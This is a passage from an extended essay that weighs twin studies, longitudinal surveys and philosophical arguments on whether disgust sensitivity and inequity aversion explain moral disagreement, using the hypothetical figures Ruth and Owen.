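Genes alone would then produce a correlation of 0.17 between disgust sensitivity and concern for purity, less than half of the 0.40 that Brandt's team found between disgust sensitivity and condemning purity violations. Even with a genetic correlation of 1, genes could produce a correlation of only 0.35. That maximum falls to 0.27 if heritability is 22% for purity, the German figure, and 34% for disgust. A substantial part of the link would have to come from the environment or from overlap between the questionnaires.

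To measure a genetic correlation, researchers compare one twin's disgust with the other twin's concern for purity. In the example, if genes are the only thing twins share that links the two traits, these scores should correlate at about 0.17 between identical twins and 0.09 between fraternal twins. Telling these correlations apart would take roughly a thousand pairs of each kind.

The 2020 study by Tybur, Wesseldijk and Jern measured both disgust proneness and contamination sensitivity, a common feature of anxiety disorders. The two traits had heritabilities of 34% and 40%, respectively, and correlated at 0.32. Genes accounted for 54% of that correlation, or about 0.17, which implies a genetic correlation of about 0.47. The non-shared environment accounted for the rest. But worrying about contamination is not a moral value, and there seems to be no comparable study of pathogen disgust and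 purity.

The closest evidence comes from Karinen and colleagues, who asked Finnish twins and siblings how wrong it is to use recreational drugs in various situations, such as at a party, and how open they were to sex outside a committed relationship. Heritability was 53% for condemning drugs and 46% for openness to uncommitted sex. People who were less open to such sex condemned drugs more, and about 75% of this link was genetic, with a genetic correlation of 0.41.

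The Association for Psychological Science's *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* misreads this as meaning that about 40% of the genes behind openness to uncommitted sex also influence views on drugs. A genetic correlation doesn't measure the proportion of genes that two traits share. Two traits could depend on exactly the same genes and still have a low genetic correlation if some of those genes raise both traits and others raise one while lowering the other.

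Drugs make a good test because, unlike many questions about purity, questions about drugs don't overlap with questions about sex. They are also relevant to what people understand by purity. Owen objects to drugs but not to casual sex, which seems somewhat unusual, since people who object to one tend to object to the other.

However, condemning drugs is genetically correlated with a person's sexual strategy, not just with disgust. *The social, political, and aesthetic implications of disgust* (2024), a doctoral dissertation that covers the heritability of the same three traits, concludes that heritable differences in both sexual disgust and openness to uncommitted sex underlie the condemnation of drugs. This is compatible with Caven's claim, but also with the theory, which Karinen and colleagues favor, that people condemn whatever threatens their way of finding and keeping partners.

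A genetic correlation also can't show by itself that one trait causes the other. The same genes might make people religious, and religion might then lead them both to avoid uncommitted sex and to condemn drugs. But the figures do allow a rough test of whether a person's sexual strategy causes her views on drugs. If it does, anything that changes the strategy, whether a gene or an experience, should change her views as well, so the genetic share of the link between the two should equal the heritability of the strategy. The genetic share is 75%, while the heritability is 46%. Measurement error could explain part of the gap, because it lowers heritability but doesn't affect the genetic share of the link. If a quarter of the variance in the strategy scores is error, the heritability of the true strategy is about 61%. That is still below 75%, which suggests that some genes affect both traits in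 some other way, although these estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

Eftedal and colleagues compared justice sensitivity with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to have more power and resources than others, which is nearly the opposite of valuing equality. People with higher principled justice sensitivity were slightly less in favor of group dominance, but the correlation was only −0.10 and the genetic correlation −0.13. If inequity aversion resembles principled justice sensitivity, it shares very little genetic influence with valuing equality.

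Opportunistic justice sensitivity had stronger links, but in the other direction. People who were more sensitive to being wronged than to wronging others more strongly favored group dominance, with a correlation of 0.27 and a genetic correlation of 0.40. They were also more opposed to immigration and foreign aid, with a genetic correlation of 0.60. So hating to do worse than others doesn't necessarily make people egalitarian, although in the Danish survey it was associated with support for redistribution.

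Opportunistic justice sensitivity also doesn't appear to cause opposition to immigration and aid. The two have a strong genetic correlation, but the correlation between their non-shared influences was −0.01. When one identical twin had become more opportunistic than the other, that twin was no more opposed to immigration, which is hard to explain if the disposition causes the attitude. Measurement error would weaken the correlation but probably not remove it completely. The corresponding correlation for group dominance was 0.22, which is more compatible with a causal effect.

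A study of this kind on disgust and purity would help Caven more than another estimate of heritability. Researchers could find identical twins who differ in how easily mold disgusts them and check whether the more easily disgusted twin is also stricter about casual sex. Neither genes nor a shared upbringing could explain such a difference. It could still come from an experience that affected both traits separately, such as one twin joining a strict church, so the researchers would also have to ask about experiences like that.

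### What the non-shared environment contains

In nearly all of these studies, the non-shared environment accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the variation. It includes experiences that only one twin has, such as an illness, a particular teacher or a bad marriage, and events that both twins go through but that affect them differently. If identical twin sisters see their parents divorce and only one becomes much more wary of casual relationships, the divorce counts as non-shared. Eftedal and colleagues add that chance molecular events during development can make people with the same genes turn out differently.

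Measurement error can be a large part of the variation not attributed to genes. When Kettlewell and colleagues corrected for inconsistent decisions in their experiment, genes accounted for 36% to 48% of the variation in risk aversion, compared with the average of 25% in earlier twin studies. Researchers could do something similar for disgust by testing twins twice, several months apart. If one identical twin is more easily disgusted than the other both times, the difference is probably real.

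Some influences that look non-shared count as genetic in a twin study. Suppose an easily disgusted girl avoids parties and makes friends at church, and her friends then make her stricter about sex. If her identical twin is just as easily disgusted and makes similar friends for the same reason, the friends' influence will make the twins alike, and researchers will attribute the similarity to genes. Caven could accept this, because he thinks that feelings and culture shape values together. But it means a high heritability doesn't show that experience is unimportant.

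Researchers have looked for specific experiences that make people more easily disgusted, without much success. For example, the studies described here found no link between disgust sensitivity and infection, although people who have often been ill might learn to be more careful. Tybur and colleagues' 2018 review describes a study of 284 adults in Bangladesh whose health records included monthly reports of diarrhea and pneumonia up to the age of five. Those who had been ill more often were no more easily disgusted as adults. Among 616 Australian students, disgust sensitivity was unrelated to how often or how recently they remembered having an infection. In a survey of over 11,000 people in 30 countries, people in countries with more infectious disease weren't more easily disgusted either.

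Motherhood looks more promising. In a Slovak study, 174 mothers reported less disgust at signs of infection than 124 women without children, perhaps because changing diapers gets people used to such things. But women who are less easily disgusted may also be more willing to have children. Comparing identical twin pairs in which only one twin is a mother would help, particularly if researchers had measured both twins' disgust beforehand. If motherhood lowers disgust sensitivity and Caven is right, mothers should also become somewhat less strict about purity, unless having children makes them stricter for other reasons.

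The lack of success may be partly because no single experience matters much. Suppose half of the variation in disgust comes from 100 equally important experiences. Each would account for 0.5% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.07. Researchers would need around 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a given one, and they would first have to think to ask about it. If the same experience makes some people more easily disgusted and others less, its average effect could be zero even in a very large sample.

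Caven's claim doesn't require anyone to identify these experiences, and for disgust the twin studies support the division he proposed between genes and the non-shared environment. But the evidence doesn't rule out that much of the non-shared part is chance or measurement error. A twin study could not tell whether Ruth is more easily disgusted than Owen because of something that happened to her when she was six or because of small accidents in how her brain developed.

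## Do politics and culture shape the feelings, instead of the other way round?

Ruth's morals may have caused her disgust at casual sex, which is the reverse of Caven's claim. She might have joined a strict church as a young woman, adopted its views on sex, and gradually come to feel disgust at what it condemns. Or the church may have taught her the views and the disgust separately, so that neither caused the other. On all three accounts, easily disgusted people will be stricter about purity, but only Caven expects Ruth's views to soften if something made her less easily disgusted.

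### Fitting morals to politics

Political scientists have tried to establish whether politics or morals come first by surveying the same people repeatedly. If politics shapes morals, people's politics in one survey should predict their moral foundations in the next better than their moral foundations predict their later politics. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested this with more than 1,000 participants in a national American survey, more than 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online. They found that political attitudes were stable and, with less certainty, that these attitudes predicted moral foundations better than the other way round. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, politics was two or three times better as a predictor. In the same article, Hatemi warns that prediction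 doesn't prove causation.

One reason for caution is that politics and moral foundations differ in how much they change. If Owen's politics were settled by 25, his moral foundations at 40 can't predict a change in them, but they could still have shaped his politics when he was a teenager. Poor measurement can have a similar effect, because noisy scores are poor predictors. Haidt raised that objection to these researchers' earlier work on Australian twins, but Hatemi and colleagues found no sign that poor measurement explained their results.

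A bigger limitation here is that the surveys compared politics with values, not with feelings. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that political judgments have emotional and genetic roots. If so, being easily disgusted might make Ruth conservative, and being conservative might make her care about purity. Caven could accept that, since Ruth's disgust would still be the starting point. But politics can't be the only route from disgust to purity, because *Disgust sensitivity relates to moral foundations independent of political ideology* found a link between the two among people with similar politics.

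Kidd and Vitriol (2021), in *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, analyzed data from 390 Americans who answered four surveys between July and November 2016. Participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for themselves and as they imagined the candidates would. Republicans changed both their own moral foundations and their picture of Donald Trump's in ways that brought the two closer. Democrats mostly changed their picture of Hillary Clinton to fit their own morals. So, at least among Republicans, influence ran in both directions between people's own morals and their view of the candidate.

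Scores for loyalty, authority and purity combined correlated at only 0.56 between July and October, so these changes were more than small fluctuations in a fixed trait. People's disgust sensitivity is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, since disgust scores are reliable over 12 weeks. Either people's values can change without their feelings changing, or the questionnaire partly measures which political side people are on. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* supports the second possibility, since how strongly ideology predicted people's moral values depended on which group the questions were about.

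Over longer periods the influence also seems to be mutual. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values and social attitudes* followed 1,044 people from 2008 to 2020. The researchers separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, and found that changes in values and attitudes, including attitudes to income equality, affected each other. This evidence shows that when a disposition correlates with answers to a values questionnaire, politics can help cause the correlation by influencing people's values. It doesn't show that politics changes how easily people are disgusted.

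### Who notices inequality

Research on inequality has come closer to testing whether politics changes the feeling. People can be upset only by inequality they notice, and egalitarians seem to notice more of it. *Ideology selectively shapes attention to inequality* (Waldfogel, Sheehy-Skeffington and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies with 8,779 people, which measured egalitarianism by how strongly people reject the idea that some groups should be above others.

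*Ideology and Perceptions of Inequality* (Waldfogel, 2022) describes three tests of how readily people notice inequality. In the first, people looked at photographs of city life, such as women getting pedicures from nail-salon workers, and listed what stood out. In the second, 1,406 people judged whether a group of men and a group of women had equal numbers of moneybags. In the third, a photograph alternated with an altered copy, such as one with a homeless man's bag removed, and people pressed a key when they spotted the change. Egalitarians did slightly better on all three. The correlations between egalitarianism and performance were 0.06 to 0.08 for the photographs of city life, 0.08 for the moneybags and 0.13 for the altered photographs. The last correlation weakened when Waldfogel accounted for how fast people noticed changes unrelated to inequality. With a correlation of 0.08, the more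 egalitarian of two people would do better only about 53% of the time.

The last two studies are more revealing because they varied who was worse off. Participants could earn money by judging accurately how long men and women had spoken in a panel discussion. Egalitarians were more accurate when women got less time, but not when men did. They were also more likely to point out an employer's bias against minorities, but not the same bias against the majority. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes should notice them whichever group is worse off. A view about which groups society treats badly therefore probably guided egalitarians' attention, and such a view is closer to a value than to inequity aversion. Still, the researchers measured people's egalitarianism without changing it, so some earlier feeling could have produced both their egalitarianism and what they noticed.

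*Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* measured how much people mind inequality in well-being, and found no relationship with their politics. This counts against the idea that people learn to dislike inequality from left-wing politics. It counts equally against Caven's expectation that people who strongly dislike inequality will lean toward redistribution, as they did in the Danish and Swiss studies. However, those studies were about money, and people may feel differently about inequality in well-being.

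### Believing the system is fair

Beliefs may also change how people feel about inequality they have already noticed. In *Economic system justification predicts muted emotional responses to inequality*, Goudarzi, Pliskin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they agreed, for example, that people who work hard almost always get what they want. About a week later, participants watched interviews with homeless people and interviews on ordinary topics, and rated their emotions from 0 to 100.

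In the first study, with 105 people, those who thought the economic system was fair reacted less to the homeless people. The second study, with 326 people, added interviews with people who have cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease, to check whether believers in the system are just less moved by suffering. The table shows how much higher each emotion was than after an ordinary interview, for people of average empathy. It compares people one standard deviation below and above the average in how fair they thought the system was:

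| Emotion | Thinks the system less fair | Thinks the system more fair |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness for the homeless person | +74 | +60 |
| Anger at the system, after the homeless person | +57 | +35 |
| Sadness for the person with cystic fibrosis | +70 | +70 |
| Anger at the system, after the person with cystic fibrosis | +28 | +19 |

The two groups felt equally sad for someone with a disease, so general coldness is not the main reason for the difference between them. They did differ somewhat in their anger at the system after the cystic fibrosis interview, perhaps because people who distrust the system were thinking of medical bills.

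People who think the system is fair might feel as much distress as others but not admit it. Goudarzi and colleagues therefore showed the interviews to 155 students while recording their sweat and the activity of the muscle that pulls the brows together in a frown. Students who thought the system was fair reacted less to the homeless people on both measures. Students also rated how good or bad they felt during the videos, but belief in the system made no reliable difference to these ratings. In the last study, students answered four short surveys a day on their phones for nine days. After meeting someone much poorer or much richer, those who thought the system less fair reported more anger and disgust.

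The causation behind these results could run in either direction. A person who feels little about poverty may find it easy to believe that the system is fair. To test whether the belief also affects the feeling, researchers have to change the belief, as Wakslak, Jost and colleagues (2007) did in *Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification*. They had people read rags-to-riches stories, which encourage the belief that anyone can succeed. Readers then felt less moral outrage and less negative emotion, and were less inclined to help the disadvantaged.

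So beliefs can change feelings about inequality, at least briefly. This weakens Caven's case in one respect. Owen may be angrier than Ruth about large fortunes only because he thinks fewer rich people earned their money.

### Learning to mind having more

People might also learn inequity aversion from others. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) tested whether adults can learn to dislike having more than someone else. This is a demanding test because acting on that dislike costs money.

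In the first experiment, 200 Americans played the ultimatum game online as responders. Offers ranged from 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. At the start, participants often refused low offers but seldom high ones. They then made 100 decisions on behalf of another responder, called the Teacher, and after each decision learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Half of the participants had a Teacher who wanted to refuse only low offers. The other half had a Teacher who also wanted to refuse offers that were unfairly generous to the Teacher. Finally, participants played for themselves again.

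Those with the second kind of Teacher became more likely to refuse generous offers. Their refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 cents, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 cents. They also came to see these offers as less fair, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then asked what people had learned about the Teacher. In the simplest models they tested, people learn separately for each kind of offer whether accepting or refusing pleases the Teacher. In the model that fitted best of the seven, called Preference Inference, people instead estimate the α and β of Fehr and Schmidt's formula for the Teacher, meaning how much the Teacher minds having less and having more. Suppose the Teacher refuses 70 cents when the proposer would keep 30. Accepting would put the Teacher 40 cents ahead, so it is worth 70 − 40β. Refusing is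 worth zero, so the Teacher must have a β of at least:

70 / 40 = 1.75

If the participant's current estimate of β is below 1.75, she raises it toward that value. If the Teacher accepts such an offer, β can be at most 1.75, so the participant lowers any higher estimate. Each of the Teacher's decisions therefore narrows the range of possible values for β.

Unlike the simplest models, this one predicts that someone who has learned that the Teacher refuses 70 cents can work out that the Teacher would refuse 90 cents too. In the model, accepting 90 cents when the proposer keeps 10 is worth 90 − 80β, so anyone with a β above 1.125 should refuse it. In a second experiment with another 200 people, participants got no feedback on the most extreme offers. They still came to refuse offers of 90 cents more often for the Teacher, and afterward their own refusal rate for these offers rose by 12 points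 relative to the other group.

However, Zhang and colleagues' preprint (2024) shows that only half of that difference came from people learning to refuse. Their refusal rate rose by about 6 points, which could be chance, while the comparison group's rate fell by about 6. People may partly have been learning from a selfish Teacher that taking more is fine. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* rated the evidence incomplete for a similar reason. A further group with an indifferent Teacher, or with no feedback, would help separate these effects.

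The β in this model also seems too large to reflect a real change in feelings. The average β in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis was 0.33, and a person with a β above 1 would throw away her own money just to be less far ahead. Making 100 decisions for a stranger seems unlikely to have given anyone so strong an aversion. Participants may instead have concluded that refusing generous offers was the proper thing to do in this game, or what the researchers wanted. Preference Inference describes how participants learned about the Teacher's preferences, so its good fit doesn't show that their own feelings changed.

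The researchers also measured the effect only once, right after the lessons, so it may have faded by the next day. The experiments make it plausible that someone who spent years among people who refuse unfair advantages would learn to mind having more than others, but they don't show that this happens.

### Parents and religion

Children have years of such lessons at home, and may learn from their parents to find cheating disgusting, much as they learn not to eat food off the floor. But the twin studies suggest that parents' teaching has little effect on how easily children are disgusted.

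Religion is the most obvious shared cause of disgust and concern about purity. A meta-analysis covering 48,971 people found that more religious people are more easily disgusted, with a correlation of 0.25. Many religions also have rules about sex and food, so religion could link disgust to concern about purity even if neither affects the other.

We can work out how strong that link would be. If religion is the only thing connecting the two, then:

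correlation of disgust with purity = (correlation of religion with disgust) × (correlation of religion with purity)

Suppose religiosity correlates at 0.5 with concern for purity. Since disgust correlates at 0.25 with religiosity, religion would then produce a correlation of about 0.13 (0.25 × 0.5) between disgust and purity. Even a perfect correlation between religiosity and purity would raise this only to 0.25, well below the 0.40 that Brandt's team found for condemning purity violations. Religion alone is therefore unlikely to explain that result, although noisy measures of religiosity could make its role look smaller than it is.

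Religion could, however, fully explain the weaker links. In the 31-country survey, pathogen disgust correlated at only about 0.10 with coldness toward gay men, and 0.13 is more than enough to account for that. But the link remained when the researchers controlled for religion, which suggests that religion did not fully explain it.

If a religious upbringing made people easily disgusted, the twin studies should have found more influence of the home. However, most of their evidence comes from Finland, and families might differ more in religion elsewhere. People also choose their religion as adults, but disgust could influence that choice, since an easily disgusted person may feel comfortable in a church with strict rules about the body. Religion would then be one of the ways disgust shapes values, and controlling for it would hide part of the effect Caven describes.

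Fear of disease is another possible common cause. People who feel threatened by infection might become both more easily disgusted and stricter about purity. The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test whether they become stricter about purity. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 237 Americans before and after the pandemic began. It found no systematic change in any moral foundation, even among the people who felt most threatened. A sample this small could miss a slight change, but the pandemic evidently didn't greatly change people's concern for purity.

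### Differences between societies

If culture shapes inequity aversion, children in different societies should develop it differently. In a 2015 study, Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children, aged 4 to 15, in seven societies. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of treats, and rejecting it left both with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave them less than the other child. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also rejected divisions that gave them more, and they began to do so later. Zhang and colleagues say children usually begin to mind having less at about age 4 and having more at about age 8.

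The TEA model fits this pattern well. Nearly everyone seems to come to dislike having less than others, but disliking having more appears to need cultural support. The dislike of having more probably matters more to Owen's view of justice, since a comfortable person who wants to tax large fortunes is not just complaining about his own share. The part of inequity aversion that matters most to Caven's claim may therefore be the part that depends most on culture.

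Differences between societies are still small compared with differences within them, at least among rich Western countries. In a rough comparison of the four broad samples that Fehr and Charness report, with each country weighted equally, only about 9% of the variation in who is inequality-averse is between countries. The rest is between people in the same country. Even 9% is probably too high, because the researchers used different methods to sort people. Including poorer countries might give a larger figure.

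The surveys offer less to compare on disgust. People in countries with more infectious disease are not more easily disgusted, and regions differ mainly in how closely disgust is associated with moral views. Ruth and Owen come from the same town, so national culture can't explain why they disagree, but their politics, friends and churches could.

### What would count against the TEA model

Most of these findings don't count against the TEA model, because it already says that culture strengthens some feelings and weakens others. Caven would expect a church to make its members more easily disgusted, or a Teacher to make people mind having more than others. He can even accept that belief in a fair economy dulls people's reaction to poverty, since this is another way a culture can teach people to disregard a feeling. But these findings don't support his model either, because a model in which feelings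 and culture shape each other can fit almost any correlation between them.

The election study is harder to reconcile with the idea that feelings shape values. If how much Republicans cared about purity really changed within four months, while they remained as easily disgusted as before, something other than feeling was determining how much it mattered to them. Caven could reply that only their questionnaire answers changed. To check this, researchers would have to measure disgust sensitivity in each survey too, and ask people to trade purity off against other values.

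People who join or leave a strict church would provide a clearer test. Researchers could measure disgust sensitivity and views about purity in several thousand young adults every year, then compare those who join or leave. If Caven is right, the more easily disgusted converts should become stricter than the others, even though they all hear the same sermons. Among those who leave, the more easily disgusted should stay stricter, provided they still take their disgust seriously. The results would count heavily against him if converts' views changed first, their disgust sensitivity changed afterwards, and their earlier sensitivity predicted neither who joined nor how strict they became.

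The Teacher experiments try to change inequity aversion itself, so they could become the kind of test that Caven's claim most needs. Researchers could repeat the lessons over several weeks, include a group with an indifferent Teacher, and check three months later whether people still refuse unfair advantages and feel bad about having them. They would then ask whether it is unjust that some people inherit fortunes. If the aversion lasted and these answers changed, that would be direct evidence that the feeling shapes the value. If the aversion lasted but the answers stayed the same, Owen's dislike of unequal shares would probably not be why he thinks justice requires a wealth tax.

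## What does this explain about moral disagreement?

Suppose Ruth and Owen came to agree about all the research on casual sex and wealth taxes. Caven thinks they could still disagree about what is right without either making a mistake. This is hard to show because people who disagree about morals usually disagree about something else too.

### Explanations that would dissolve a disagreement

Caven calls a moral disagreement fundamental if two people are in the same circumstances, understand the non-moral facts the same way and reason without error, but still reach different conclusions about what is morally best. A fundamental disagreement can still end, since Ruth might come to care less about purity as she gets older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement describes such cases as especially troublesome for moral realists, who think there are objective moral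 truths. If people still disagree under the best possible conditions for finding those truths, it is hard to see how anyone could know them.

Four other explanations could explain away a moral disagreement. People may live in different circumstances. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik of Uganda abandoned babies and elderly relatives, but he visited during a famine, and critics have questioned his account. People may also believe different facts. The Akan of West Africa condemn sex with a mother's sister's child but encourage it with a father's sister's child. They believe that people inherit blood only from their mothers, so they consider only the mother's sister's child a blood relative. People may reason badly, for example by concluding that the death penalty deters murder because one state had fewer murders after introducing it. Self-interest may also distort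 their judgment, as it probably did for slave owners who called slavery natural. Caven accepts this last explanation only when someone has an obvious reason to be biased, because otherwise anyone could use it to dismiss an opponent.

Ruth and Owen grew up in the same circumstances, but self-interest may still explain part of their disagreement. Some evolutionary psychologists think people condemn casual sex because it threatens their own way of keeping a partner. If so, Ruth's view may serve her interests even if she has never thought about it that way. Owen may also gain from redistribution if he has a low income.

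### Evidence from other cultures

In the mid-20th century, the philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that none of these explanations could account for. Hopi children in the American Southwest kept birds and small animals as pets, and played with them roughly enough to break their bones and eventually kill them. The village elders knew and saw nothing wrong with it. Brandt asked whether they thought that animals feel no pain or would be rewarded in an afterlife. They held no such beliefs, so he concluded that the Hopi and white Americans simply had different attitudes to animal suffering.

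The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams made two objections to Brandt's argument. The first is that people from different cultures may not be judging the same act. If people in one society kill their aging parents to spare them a slow death, they don't see this the way we see murder, and an interviewer may never uncover all the beliefs behind that difference. The second is that Brandt assumed Westerners agree with one another. Many Western parents give their children pets that the children then neglect, and many people are untroubled by factory farms.

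Caven answers the first objection by arguing that people from different cultures understand each other well enough to trade and negotiate, and that it would be strange if culture could change every kind of belief except values. He answers the second by arguing that Brandt needs only a difference between averages. Both replies are reasonable, but Brandt interviewed only a small number of people in one community. Moody-Adams's first objection is also weaker when applied to Ruth and Owen, who learned what things mean in the same town.

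John Doris and Alexandra Plakias based a newer case on two sets of studies. In one, American and Chinese participants read about officials who frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Most of the Americans thought this was wrong. The Chinese participants were more likely to find it acceptable and to blame the potential rioters. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer in prison. In the other set, Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared attitudes to violence in the American South and North. About 80% of southerners and 65% of northerners strongly agreed that a man has the right to kill to defend his family. Critics point out that the remaining northerners may have agreed too, but less strongly. Caven answers that a difference in how strongly people agree can still reflect a difference in how much they value honor or nonviolence.

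The same figures show that culture explains little about any two individuals. If a southerner and a northerner were picked at random, the chance that only one of them strongly agreed would be about 41% (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65). For two random northerners, it would be about 46%. So even when average attitudes differ between cultures, most of the disagreement can be among people of the same culture, which is where Caven thinks differences in feeling matter.

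### The argument from feelings

Caven's argument has four steps:

1. How much weight people give a value depends partly on how strongly they feel about what it concerns.
2. People differ in how strongly they feel because of their genes and individual experiences, not because some of them reason better.
3. Two people can therefore know the same facts, reason equally well and still weigh the same values differently.
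4. So some disagreements would survive full information, and they need not be anyone's mistake.

The twin studies support the second step fairly well. But feelings aren't completely independent of reasoning, since beliefs can change how people feel about inequality, at least briefly.

There is less support for the first step, since most attempts to make people judge more harshly by disgusting them have found little or no effect. Even if feelings cause the whole correlation between disgust sensitivity and condemning purity violations, they leave most disagreement unexplained. Suppose half of a town condemns casual sex, so two residents picked at random disagree 50% of the time. If we pick two who are equally easily disgusted, they will still disagree about 45% of the time if disgust sensitivity and condemnation correlate at 0.40. At 0.15, the correlation between pathogen disgust and women's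 coldness toward promiscuous people, they will disagree about 49% of the time. (These figures assume that both traits are normally distributed.)

Differences in disgust sensitivity could still matter a good deal between people who are far apart on the scale. If one person is a standard deviation more easily disgusted than average and another is a standard deviation less, the first will be the stricter one about 73% of the time if disgust sensitivity and strictness correlate at 0.40, and about 58% of the time if they correlate at 0.15. Caven says only that some disagreement would remain even if everyone had full information, so even a weak influence could be enough to support that claim.

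But disgust can cause a moral disagreement without making it fundamental. If Ruth condemns casual sex because her disgust makes her believe it damages people, her disagreement with Owen is partly about facts, and better information could end it. The findings of Schein and colleagues on harm make this a real possibility. The dispute about wealth taxes may depend even more on facts, since beliefs about the causes of inequality mattered much more than inequity aversion in the Danish survey.

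Caven replies that people often interpret facts to fit their moral views. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants criticized the study they disliked, accepted the other at face value, and tended to end up with stronger views than before. So new information may not reduce disagreement. But reading evidence in a biased way is a reasoning error, so the experiment can't show that the disagreement would persist if people reasoned well.

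A survey of American police chiefs gives Caven more support. The chiefs thought the death penalty was a poor deterrent, yet supported it far more than the general public did. This suggests that many of them valued retribution for its own sake, although they may have had other factual reasons, such as making sure that murderers never get out of prison.

The last step, that nobody need be mistaken, depends on what counts as a mistake. A moral realist could say that Ruth gives purity too much weight even though her facts and logic are perfect. Some philosophers consider any influence of emotion a distortion, while others think emotions can help us notice what matters. David Brink would add that people who haven't thought systematically about their moral beliefs are not yet in a good position to judge. Moral philosophers have thought systematically about theirs for centuries and still disagree,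 which Caven and the philosopher Brian Leiter take as evidence of fundamental disagreement. But nobody seems to have tested whether philosophers' feelings explain their disagreements.

### Disagreeing or talking past each other

If feelings also change what people mean by moral words, some people who seem to disagree may only be using the same word for different things. An American and a Briton who argue about whether football players may throw the ball to each other have different games in mind, and both can be right. Suppose Ruth uses "just" to mean that people keep what they honestly earned, while Owen uses it to mean that nobody has far more than anyone else. The same large fortune could then be just in her sense and unjust in his.

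Many moral realists reply that people can talk about the same thing while having very different beliefs about it. People who argued about which metals were gold, long before anyone understood gold's chemistry, were still arguing about gold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Richard Boyd thinks moral words work similarly. They refer to whatever property causally regulates our use of them, even if we often misapply them. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with an imaginary planet whose people use "right" to guide their actions just as we do. In the example, duties regulate how those people use the word, while what produces the most happiness regulates how we use it. Boyd's theory implies that the two peoples would be talking about different properties, but if they condemned a lie that we approved of, we would surely be disagreeing with them.

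R. M. Hare had used a similar example in 1952 to argue that moral disagreement is not a conflict of beliefs. He imagined groups that use "good" to commend very different things. Hare thought they disagree because of what they commend, even if they use "good" for different properties. Some relativists, who think moral statements are true or false only by a person's or group's standards, give a similar answer. On their view, Ruth's and Owen's statements may both be true, but their attitudes conflict, and the country can't have both the tax laws they want.

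Ruth and Owen may instead disagree about what "justice" should mean. This would matter to both of them, because people treat the injustice of a law as a reason to change it. But Ruth and Owen would then have to mean the same thing by "should", so the same problem may arise with that word.

Van Gorkum (2020), in *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement*, argues that people can have more genuine disagreements than critics think, even if ordinary moral talk contains several concepts of morality. Dogramaci (2021) argues that, on some leading theories of how thoughts get their content, moral disagreement can't be used to support skepticism or relativism.

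Ruth and Owen could check whether they are only arguing about the word "just" by agreeing not to use it. If they still disagree about whether the state should take part of an honestly earned fortune, their dispute is about more than language. This problem doesn't arise when people differ only in how much weight they give to values.

### Does the feeling discredit the view?

Owen might tell Ruth that she objects to casual sex only because it disgusts her. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which explains where a belief came from to show that the person has no good reason to hold it. One version starts from the idea that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it using the same method. If Ruth would have approved of casual sex had she been slightly less easily disgusted, then even if her view is correct, she seems to be right only by luck.

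The same argument applies to Owen, who might have condemned casual sex if he had been more easily disgusted. Its strength also depends on the strength of the link between disgust and the moral view. Even if the whole correlation of 0.40 is causal, making Ruth somewhat less easily disgusted would probably change her mind only if she was already close to the borderline. So the weak effects that limit Caven's explanation of disagreement also limit the debunking argument.

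The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks disgust can guide us to the truth. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), he argued that disgust at human cloning reveals important values, and that people who no longer feel it lack a kind of wisdom. But disgust has also supported terrible causes. Many white Americans once felt it at interracial marriage, and defended laws against it in the language of purity.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust should play no part in moral or legal judgment, partly because people have often portrayed groups they hate, such as Jews, as dirty or diseased to make others feel disgust at them. She thinks anger and guilt can play a legitimate role. Daniel Kelly adds that harmless things easily trigger disgust because it evolved to help people avoid infection, where a false alarm matters little. He also thinks disgust too readily leads people to dehumanize others,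 even in a good cause.

Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, argue that liberal critics of disgust apply a double standard. The critics focus on disgust at gay people and ethnic minorities, but people also feel disgust at hypocrisy, cheating and racism, and campaigners have used it against smoking. Other emotions also contribute to atrocities. Clark and Fessler also find some comparisons between emotions circular. Scholars rank anger above disgust partly because anger is associated with guilt and disgust with shame, but they rank shame low partly because it is closely tied to anger.

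This is a fair criticism of anyone who objects only to conservative uses of disgust. It doesn't answer Kelly, who objects to liberal uses as well, and it doesn't show that disgust is reliable. If people can learn to feel disgust at either interracial marriage or the laws against it, they can't use the feeling to decide which is wrong. Clark and Fessler reject Kass's argument for much the same reason. They think disgust reveals a person's values, whether or not those values are correct, and is useful because it shows others that the person disapproves.

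Disgust is a problem partly because people seem to acquire it much more easily than they lose it. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that after months of dissecting bodies, medical students were less disgusted by cold corpses but just as disgusted as before by touching a body that was still warm. People have had more success controlling their reactions. Inge Schweiger Gallo and colleagues found that people felt less disgust at blood if they had planned in advance to stay calm when they saw it, and other researchers have found similar effects. Someone who is disgusted by a group of people may be unable to lose that disgust but still able to keep it from affecting how they treat the group.

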